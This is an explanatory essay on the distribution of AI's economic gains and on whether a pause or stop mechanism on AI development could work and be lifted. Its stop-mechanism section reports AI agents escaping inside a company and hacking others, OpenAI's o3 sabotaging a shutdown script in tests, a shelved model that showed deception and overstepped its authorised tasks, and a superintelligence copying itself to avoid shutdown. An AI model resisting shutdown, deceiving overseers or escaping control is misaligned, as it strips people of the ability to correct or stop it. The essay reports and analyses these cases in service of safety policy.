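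Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think that inequality would grow without limit if AI and robots could replace workers completely. In the past, somebody with more machines also needed more workers, so investment pushed wages up. With full automation, a rich person could keep reinvesting without sharing the proceeds with employees. Trammell and Patel conclude that people who were already wealthy at the start would end up owning almost everything, unless governments imposed a steeply progressive tax on capital, probably worldwide.

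The technology writer Ben Thompson replied that people will still want things made by other people. Musicians, teachers and nurses could then keep earning a living, and Jones also thinks that people may choose to value art, music and sport for the human involvement. But if capital owners receive 95 per cent of income, most of the paying customers will be capital owners, which is close to the patronage that Koopman fears. Other critics, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, doubt that today's property rights would survive such a change, in which case owning shares would not protect people either.

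Falling prices could also spread the gains. Jones shows that information technology's share of American GDP has stayed at around 2 to 3 per cent since the mid-1980s, although computers are now everywhere, because their prices fell so quickly. If AI companies compete hard, their customers may likewise get most of the benefit. But lower prices don't help people with no income, and land and energy may not get cheaper if data centres are bidding for both.

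Present fortunes are too small to provide abundance for everybody. Fore reports that Musk's wealth has risen by some $300 billion in 2026, more than the second-richest person owns. Divided equally, that increase would give each person on Earth about $37. So redistribution would not be enough without growth in output.

### Why a government would share the gains

Governments have practical reasons to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and the state needs people to staff its offices and army. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove these reasons. They compare this to the "resource curse", in which a ruler funded by oil can neglect schools and ignore protests. A ruler funded by data centres might do the same.

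Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue for its citizens. Countries that discovered oil under weak or autocratic governments have often done far worse. This suggests that a country's institutions before the money arrives matter more than the money itself.

The treatment of older Americans is another reason for hope. Most no longer work, and they pay less tax than they once did, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them, take about a third of the federal budget. Politicians fund these programs because older people vote. If votes still influence politicians, a population that no longer works could protect itself in the same way.

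Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system staging a takeover. Elections bind a government partly because workers can strike, officials can refuse to cooperate and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do all those jobs, a government that cancels an election no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The losses also reinforce one another, since people with little economic power have less influence on politics, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

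Pensioners have never lived under a government that didn't depend on its people, because there have always been younger workers. So their example is better evidence about a world where AI does half of all work than about one where it does all of it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people should settle how to share the gains from AI while governments still depend on them.

### Countries without a leading AI company

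Amodei puts output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world while doing little for everyone else. He calculates that sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years if it grew by 20 per cent a year.

In Amodei's dream scenario, the region's economy grows by about 20 per cent a year. If its population stayed the same, $2,000 per person would become about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, roughly China's level. But the population is growing by about 2.5 per cent a year, so the figure after ten years would be about $9,700, and catching up with China would take 12 years rather than ten. The fastest-growing East Asian economies managed about 10 per cent a year in the late 20th century, half the rate Amodei hopes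 for.

Those economies grew by selling the products of cheap labour. If robots can make clothes and phones more cheaply in Ohio, a poor country can no longer grow this way, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to end this kind of catch-up. Amodei also acknowledges that automation could make it harder for countries to industrialise, and that corruption and weak institutions could hinder progress. He still hopes AI could help poor countries choose better economic policies.

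He is more optimistic about health, and guesses that perhaps half of the medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. A single-dose malaria vaccine, for instance, would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment. HIV drugs were slow to reach poor countries, but eventually reached millions of people there. Effective combination therapy became available in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year. Yet at the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the more than 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were receiving it. Two decades later, after donors had spent tens of billions of dollars, more than 20 million were receiving it.

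So Amodei's timetable could be met, but only if production is cheap and donors have a reason to pay. His strategy adds a political condition. He suggests a coalition of democracies build a lead in AI, then offer the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Under that plan, a sick person's access to a cure could depend on whether their government agrees to support the coalition. People in an autocracy, who cannot vote for a different policy, might wait longest.

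### Taxes, public funds and the windfall clause

In the example of tenfold growth, very little redistribution is needed to keep workers from losing out. Total wages fell from 60 to 50, so restoring them would take 10 units, about 1 per cent of what capital owners receive. Giving workers 60 per cent of the larger economy would take 550 units, or 58 per cent of capital income. Jones observes that if AI changes everything, there will be an enormous amount to redistribute, though he suspects that the transition may be hard.

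Taxation is the obvious way to share abundance widely. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Amodei's proposal to fund long-term income support through taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Korinek and Lee Lockwood think governments could at first rely more on consumption taxes, but would have to tax AI systems directly if those systems later absorb most resources themselves.

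Capital that can move abroad is hard to tax. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but by January 2026 they had agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Most leading AI companies are American. A national tax also helps only the country that collects it, unless its voters are willing to send money abroad.

A public ownership fund would give citizens a claim on profits without a new tax each year. Knight reports that Altman now prefers public wealth funds, or a guaranteed share of computing power, to cash payments alone. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares on behalf of 5.6 million people. Alaska voted to create its fund in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through its main pipeline, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

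The date a fund buys shares matters because shares are cheaper before a boom. In the worked example, capital income rises almost 24-fold, so a fund that bought early would do extremely well. A government that waited would have to buy at the higher price or take the shares without paying for them. But investors may already expect some of this growth, in which case even an early purchase would be expensive. A fund large enough to replace most wages would also have to own more than half of all capital, which would give whoever ran it enormous power.

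The third proposal is a windfall clause. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. In one version, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and a company made $5 trillion in profit, it would owe about $809 billion, or roughly $100 for each person alive.

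A company gives up almost nothing by signing while such profits are unlikely, but it has a strong reason to refuse once they are close. The clause can also send money to countries that have no power to tax the company. However, it is hard to enforce, and companies can drop such commitments. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, then removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its non-profit foundation kept about a quarter of the shares, so the public kept part of its claim to the profits.

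| Scheme | What it requires | When people must agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A government that can reach mobile capital and wants to share the revenue | At any time, as long as voters can still compel the government |
| Public ownership fund | Money or shares to start with, and rules against misuse | Before share prices reflect most of the gains |
| Windfall clause | A contract that courts will enforce against a very powerful company | Before companies know who will earn the windfall |

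Taxes are the most flexible of these, and a government could raise them after seeing how large the gains are. But that relies entirely on political power that citizens might have lost by then. A fund that already pays a dividend is harder to abolish, since every recipient would notice. So a modest fund, set up early, is a sensible precaution even for people who expect wages to hold up.

### Whether the worst off should want speed

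In the model where society runs a risky AI for a number of years, Jones shows that the acceptable risk depends on how much a person already consumes. As before, the limit is the growth rate divided by the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and that value is lower for poorer people. With growth of 10 per cent, the highest acceptable yearly risks are:

| Yearly consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
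|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

If γ is 2, someone on $20,000 should accept five times as much risk as someone on $80,000. If γ is 1, the two should accept about the same risk. Jones does not give these figures, but they follow from his formula.

The formula gives implausible results for much poorer people. In the model with γ at 2, a life is worse than death if the person consumes less than about $5,700 a year. More than half of humanity lives on less than that, and very few of them would say their lives are worse than death. Jones is probably right that poverty is a reason to accept more risk for higher living standards, but his equation is not a reliable way to estimate how much risk a farmer in Malawi would accept.

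Bostrom makes a similar argument about age and illness. Under his timing formula from earlier, the risk of catastrophe a person should accept at launch rises steeply with their own death rate. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, a 50-year-old whose yearly risk of death is 0.4 per cent should want to wait until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to about 3 per cent. An 80-year-old with a 5 per cent yearly risk of death should want to launch when the risk of catastrophe is 32 per cent, and a patient with a 50 per cent chance of dying within the year when it is about 80 per cent.

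The poor tend to have fewer years left to wait, as well as less money. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that this narrows the gap in average remaining years without closing it.

Suppose half the population were the 50-year-olds just described and half were the 80-year-olds. If everyone counted equally, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to 20 per cent. A prioritarian who counted the older half double would launch earlier, when the risk had fallen to 24 per cent.

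The calculation depends on whether the old are worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of counting lifespan and tests some of them on a hypothetical case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose.

| What makes a person better off | Who has the stronger claim to the dose | Effect on the launch date |
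|---|---|---|
| Having more years left | The 20-year-old | Earlier |
| Having lived more years already | The ten-year-old | Pulls towards later |
| Having a longer life in total | Neither | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70 (the "full cup") | Neither | Much later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years people have already lived, because he finds it implausible that a ten-year-old has a better claim than someone older just because he has lived less. He finds it more plausible to count total lifespan. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 will probably have the shortest total lives, because children will benefit from decades of medical progress and people over 100 have already lived longer than most children will. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would then favour the old, and therefore an earlier launch. But many children in poor countries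 die young, so the overall effect is unclear.

The full cup view, by contrast, favours more caution about launching. If years beyond 70 add little, a successful launch is worth less. The young also become the worst off, because they might not reach 70, and a failed launch would ensure that they don't. People over 70 have already had what matters, so their urgency counts for little. If the 80-year-olds in the example counted for only a tenth as much as the 50-year-olds, that change alone would lower the launch threshold from 20 per cent to about 7.

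Bostrom's reason for rejecting the full cup view holds only if superintelligence can restore people's health, rather than just keep them alive in their present condition.

People may also want something other than what is best for themselves. A grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer to hurry for hers. Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

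### If the gains go to somebody else

All these arguments for speed assume that the poor, the sick and the old would receive the benefits. Poverty is a reason to accept the risk only for people who share in the gains. For the person who consumes $20,000 a year and has a γ of 2, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 4 to 0.4 per cent a year if AI raised their income by only 1 per cent a year instead of 10. That is half the limit for someone on $80,000 who gets the full 10 per cent.

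Medicine raises the same difficulty. Developers might hurry in order to help old people, but if half the health benefits take up to ten years to reach the poorest countries, as Amodei guesses, many old people there would die before the treatment arrived. Even in the United States, fewer than half of 80-year-olds live to 90. For many old people in the poorest countries, an early launch would not meet Hansson's requirement that those exposed to a risk should benefit.

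Delay can therefore be valuable even when it does nothing for safety. Someone might have 40 years left on average, and a launch with a 10 per cent risk of killing them could lead to a treatment that gives them 1,400. If they have a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment, an immediate launch gives them about 158 years on average. If governments instead spent five years arranging access and raised that chance to nine in ten, the average would be about 1,000 years, even allowing for the chance of dying in the meantime. But governments might spend the five years arguing and agree on nothing, in which case the delay would not help the poor.

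Priority for the worst off also gives developers no reason to take risks for their own benefit. They stand to gain the most money, while 8 billion people share the danger. The employees of a 10,000-person company make up about one in a million of the people at risk. Jones says that AI companies do not take into account the risks they impose on everyone else. Bostrom sets aside such differences, along with the advantages for citizens of leading countries, because his paper is about when to launch rather than who profits.

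In Jones's model, with risk aversion (γ) at 2 or 3, very rich people should be the most cautious, which makes the behaviour of AI company leaders look odd. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. They may also think the danger is smaller, or want the glory and influence that Bostrom lists. Whatever the reason, their willingness to go ahead is poor evidence that a launch would be good for a patient in Lagos. A developer who wants to hurry for that patient's sake could sign a windfall clause and guarantee access to the medicine before launching.

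## Whether a stop mechanism would work and could be lifted again

Delaying a launch can make it safer and give governments time to arrange who gets the benefits, but only if people can start and end the delay. Today an operator can usually switch off a single system and a company can hold back a release, but nobody can halt the whole industry.

### Switching off a running system

A model runs as a program on chips in data centres, so its operator can stop it by ending the program or cutting the power. This is the easiest halt to reverse, because the operator can restart the model from its stored weights. But this only works if the operator controls every copy and knows what the copies are doing. Some companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them.

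A stop mechanism is little use until someone realises it is needed, and even a company that keeps its weights private can lose track of its models. In a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, quickly reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July.

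A model may also interfere with the switch. In 2025, the research group Palisade tested whether models would let a script shut down their computer partway through a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. Somebody outside the computer could still have cut the power, but a superintelligence might first copy itself elsewhere or persuade that person not to.

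*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes when an AI system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a system estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to people. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets a well-informed person decide, that person will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, for an average of 5, so the system does better by leaving the switch under human control. It gains nothing from this if it is already certain what people want, or if it has a different goal. Developers do not yet know how to reliably give a model the right kind of uncertainty.

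### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. The companies set the limits themselves, and each has its own rules for applying them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company's leaders decide on the advice of an internal safety group. They may loosen the requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

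Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It allows the company to pause release or further development if a model reaches a listed danger level before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment to delay development if its leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under this rule, a company in second place could keep going. If every company adopted the rule and agreed that the risk was significant, the leader would stop and the others would stop as they caught up, until the whole industry had paused. But a single company that saw little danger could keep developing and overtake the rest.

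These rules do sometimes stop a release. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI triggered the halt, decided what would end it, and ended it within weeks by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It gave up some revenue by shelving the first model, which is evidence that company tests can matter.

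The case is less reassuring about training, because OpenAI went on to produce a more advanced model. rahulxyz (2026) complains in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies have done almost nothing to slow down since their chief executives signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023. They released record-breaking models after agreeing this September that the industry should pace itself. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra partly answers this complaint, but it involved only one release.

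A halt on releases also leaves a company free to use the model internally. Some of the worried insiders Mills interviewed for Axios are debating whether to keep future models inside the company. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is surely right if the model helps build its own successor.

### What governments can order

Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A provider can regain market access by meeting the Commission's requirements.

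However, a company that lost the European market could continue training in the United States. The law also may not cover internal testing, the most dangerous stage. In October, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers think a research exemption applies to the companies' internal tests.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The libertarian magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the ban would cover existing systems. Drafting such a ban is difficult because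 the law has to describe dangerous systems before anyone has built them, and a broad description will include some harmless ones. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

### What countries have discussed, and a draft treaty

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to secure a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It would not include a power to halt anything, though the independent checks could supply evidence for a halt.

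The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", though Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he gave no details. The incident channel would at least let one government ask the other to stop something quickly.

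For an actual halt, the most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It limits the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.

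Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, so the agreement would control the chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the forbidden amount of training, but only a week to reach the amount that requires approval.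 This limit would stop a small group from quickly training a forbidden model, but the group could still train a smaller one without the required approval.

A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and could change the limits. Members could put sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think it is worth these drawbacks, but admit that the political will does not yet exist.

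The plan also calls for the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. Companies have already automated a growing share of that work, so part of the plan is out of date after a year.

### If rivals carry on

Amodei's argument that authoritarian governments would continue has a commercial version. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety measures cost money and time, and that a company can afford them only if it is ahead. If the leaders paused, weaker competitors would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The post's sponsor is Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, though Decker says that his views are independent.)

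The blogger Scott Alexander has made a related case against "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Alexander still supports a global pause but objects to making unilateral stops the main strategy. If a global pause fails, Alexander would prefer that careful companies build a lead and then use it to work on safety. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), on the blog of Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, objects that this amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side accelerate towards a technology they believe is dangerous.

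*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause that one company could try and then reverse. The company stops its research on new capabilities, moves the staff to safety work and products, and invites others to join. If they don't, it resumes. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than writing a definition for everyone. Irving concedes that deciding when to resume would be hard, because rivals' reactions are ambiguous and companies rarely act on such evidence. The company would also have little time to judge those reactions. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American halt, so a three-month trial would use half the lead.

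Whether two rival countries can stop together depends on what each thinks it would gain by racing while the other stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 80 if both stop and 50 if both race. A country that stops while its rival races gets 40.

- If racing alone is worth 60, because a hurried superintelligence would probably kill the winner too, each country should halt as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will.
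- If racing alone is worth 90, each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

Inspections can keep a joint halt in place even when a country would gain more by racing alone. Suppose a joint halt is worth 80 to each country, racing alone is worth 90, and an ordinary race, which follows if a cheat is caught, is worth 50. Cheating is then worth less on average than halting if inspectors catch more than a quarter of cheats. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the other side would respond to the cheating it detects.

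China's intentions also matter. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that an American race could provoke China to join, and that the United States might lose, the rivalry might lead to war, or humans might lose control of AI. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may misjudge each other's strength. Inspectors can count chips, but that would not reveal a secret improvement in methods.

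The argument that rivals would keep going is strong against a long halt by one company or country, but much weaker against a joint halt with inspections or a short trial that ends if nobody follows.

### A sudden jump when the halt ends

If a halt stops developers from training larger models but still lets them buy chips and improve their methods, they will be able to make a much bigger leap when it ends. Bostrom thinks such a leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between.

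The longer a halt lasts, the more developers can do with the same budget when it ends. Suppose that each year, better methods make training three times as efficient and a dollar buys a third more computing power. Developers could then do twice as much with the same budget after six months, four times as much after a year, and about 1,000 times as much after five years. A six-month halt would cause a jump that the industry has handled before, but a five-year halt could cause a larger one than anyone has experienced.

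The draft agreement is meant to prevent this by restricting both training and research into better methods. Governments could also raise the limit in stages. If they tripled it every six months, for instance, it would rise a hundredfold in about two years, and people could test the models at each stage.

This objection does not fit well with wolajacy's prediction that a pause would bring on an AI winter. If investors lost interest, companies would buy fewer chips and fund less research, so the jump would be smaller. Companies that kept buying chips throughout the halt would be eager to use them afterwards, which would make restarting easy. A pause might suffer badly from one of these problems, but probably not from both.

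### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

How much surveillance a ban on AI training would require depends partly on the size of the training runs it covers. Max Hodak objected that a ban would require exhaustive surveillance, but the pause that Dan Hendrycks proposed on the same panel covers only the biggest runs, so enforcing it would mean watching a limited number of enormous data centres. Nuclear inspectors similarly track uranium and plutonium without surveilling everyone.

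Hodak's point becomes stronger over time. If training methods still became three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100 chips today would need only about 14 after six years. That is below the draft agreement's limit of 16, so inspectors would have to search offices and garages. The alternative is to stop people from improving the methods. Scher and colleagues propose doing this through legal bans on some research, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. But researchers can take what they know across borders, and policing ideas is far more intrusive than counting chips. It would also affect people who may not intend to build anything dangerous.

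Bostrom worries that the machinery for enforcing a pause could make the future more totalitarian. Scher and colleagues think their agreement carries less of this risk than the present course, since AI can be used for mass surveillance and to concentrate power. Both could be right, depending on how long the agreement lasts. Monitoring data centres for a year would change little in most people's lives, whereas a decades-long halt would probably require the kind of surveillance Hodak fears.

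### What the time would buy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, objects that a pause without a plan would add little safety. If researchers don't know what to do with an extra year, they may be no closer to an answer at the end of it.

According to Constantin, Hendrycks would have companies use the meantime to close the loopholes that let users get round safety rules and to help repair weaknesses in power grids and similar infrastructure. Irving would move capability researchers to alignment. These plans would put skilled people to work on safety immediately, but neither guarantees a way to give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend. Making today's models harder to misuse is much easier than showing that a far more capable system would have those goals.

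Patel's objection is therefore a good reason to write the research plan before the pause begins. The plan should specify how much computing power safety researchers will get, which questions they will work on and what result would count as progress. Without a way to measure progress, nobody could tell whether to extend the pause or give up on it.

A pause would give hospitals, banks and governments time to prepare for models that already exist, whether or not research advanced in the meantime. Bostrom warns, however, that they would wait longer for better AI defences.

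### Whether a pause would ever end

wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk, and thinks now may be the best chance anyone gets. The essay supports its prediction of an AI winter with evidence that AI's seemingly exponential progress disappears after allowing for how much money companies invested.

Grace replies that people who fear a permanent halt seem to trust their present selves far more than their future ones. Grace argues that they would make a huge sacrifice to have the decision made now, even though people in the future will know more and can still choose to build AI if it is as good as its supporters hope.

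Bostrom describes two ways in which future people might keep postponing the launch anyway. The first is procrastination. A government might sincerely intend to launch but want to wait a little longer each time the date arrived, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. The second could happen even without procrastination. Waiting suits the people in charge because they are usually neither very old nor very ill, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same interest in waiting have replaced them.

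If safety keeps improving, the second process looks more like a long delay than a permanent ban. On Bostrom's formula, a 50-year-old official would wait until the risk fell to 3 per cent, instead of launching at the 6 per cent that is best for people now alive as a whole. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the extra wait is about six and a half years. Many patients would die in that time, but the official's successors would face a lower risk each year and would eventually want to launch.

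Endless postponement therefore needs another cause, such as the swimmer's kind of impatience, a stigma against AI, or a rule that lets a few people block a restart. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, and he worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. These arrangements would also be the best at stopping rivals.

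In the discussion *AI pause can be the best course of action*, one contributor accepts that restarting after a pause could be politically hard, but says critics should judge the best realistically achievable pause rather than one that makes no attempt to avoid bad side effects. That is fair to supporters of a pause, provided they describe the realistic version.

### Which kind of pause has which problem

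Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause could backfire, several of which could result from campaigning for one even if it never happens. If no catastrophe follows an ignored warning, people may stop listening to the person who gave it. Campaigners may become extreme or violent, AI companies may unite defensively and sideline safety researchers, and governments may conclude that such an important technology is worth racing for. A pause that comes too early could also use up the public's patience before a pause would help most.

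He then distinguishes three kinds of pause, which have very different weaknesses.

| Problem | One leading company uses up its lead | One government orders a halt | Countries agree on a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on | Yes, so it ends within months | Yes, in other countries | Only in secret or outside the agreement |
| Jump afterwards | Small | Larger if the halt is long | Potentially very large |
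| Surveillance | None needed | Inside one country | Worldwide |
| Becomes permanent | Very unlikely | Possible | Most likely |

A company that is ahead of its competitors can pause to do safety work without a regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is strong, the competitor may agree to stop as well. But Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months, so there is little time for safety work.

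A government can make everyone in its country pause for longer. It may also exempt the military, and AI work could then move from companies into secret programmes with less oversight and more focus on weapons. That could make it easier for a leader to use AI to seize power. Officials might also add paperwork without reducing the danger. Bostrom thinks a halt would be easier to lift if it came from practical expert judgement rather than a mass movement against AI. He sees a theoretical advantage in a law that permits AI once it meets safety standards, but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

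An international ban could cover military projects too, if inspectors had access to them. But countries might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. A long halt could also cause a recession and make people see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are level and about to build something dangerous. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. This avoids most of the problems in the table's last column. It would do little about smaller countries or secret sites, but those are unlikely to overtake the two leaders in a few months. The pause would be too short if, as Lifland thinks, making superintelligence safe will take many years.

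### How earlier halts ended

In July 1974, the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. Scientists largely complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules based on each experiment's risk. Low-risk work could be done in ordinary laboratories, riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

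The moratorium lasted about seven months. It had a narrow target, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. Scientists could also work in small steps and relax the rules as results came in. But few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and nobody had yet built an industry on it. AI companies have far more money at stake.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at government laboratories, the United States paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and promised to settle on a policy for such work. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing projects one by one. So a government can end a pause on dangerous research, though this one lasted more than three years. It covered only federal funding, and privately funded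 and foreign laboratories could continue. The government could still impose another pause later, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered one on funding for dangerous research of this type.

The 2023 open letter on AI had no such effect. In it, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched the AI company xAI a few months later. The letter gave a duration and a rough limit, but nobody had the power to enforce them, and no company could be sure that others would stop.

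That failure does not seem to have discredited later warnings, which Bostrom fears unheeded calls might do. *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's September essay both won support inside the industry.

Whaling is the best example of a temporary pause that became indefinite. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to review the decision by 1990. The suspension is still in force. Changing it takes a three-quarters majority, so a minority that opposes all whaling can keep it in place even for species that have recovered. The suspension also didn't stop everyone, as Norway formally objected and continues to hunt, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Many people are glad that the suspension survived, but anyone who voted for it as a temporary measure got a lasting one instead.

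### What would make a stop usable and reversible

The whaling commission set a date to review its halt on whaling, but the halt continued if members could not agree. A pause on AI would be easier to lift if it ended by default, for instance after six months, unless the people in charge voted to renew it. But it could then expire while the systems were still unsafe, so expiry should allow only the next step, such as a threefold increase in the training limit. Launching a superintelligence should need separate approval by more than a bare majority.

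The mechanism needs a trigger that people agree on beforehand and someone with the authority to act on it. The trigger might be a failed alignment test, an escape from a test environment or evidence that a model is improving its successors faster than people can check them. A company should be able to stop its own work immediately, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. An outside regulator should have the same power, since a company under pressure from investors may ignore its own rules. The power must cover training and internal use as well as public release.

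Governments would also have to prepare the slowest parts of a stop mechanism in advance, because finding thousands of chips and training inspectors could take longer than building the next model. A register of large chip clusters would not restrict research, and a government that kept one would lose little if it never ordered a halt. Countries could test the inspections by agreeing to leave a few data centres idle for a week.

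The powers to inspect and prohibit should expire with the halt, so that renewing the surveillance also requires a public decision. Narrow medical AI and safety research should continue during the halt, and officials could consider the results when deciding whether to extend it.
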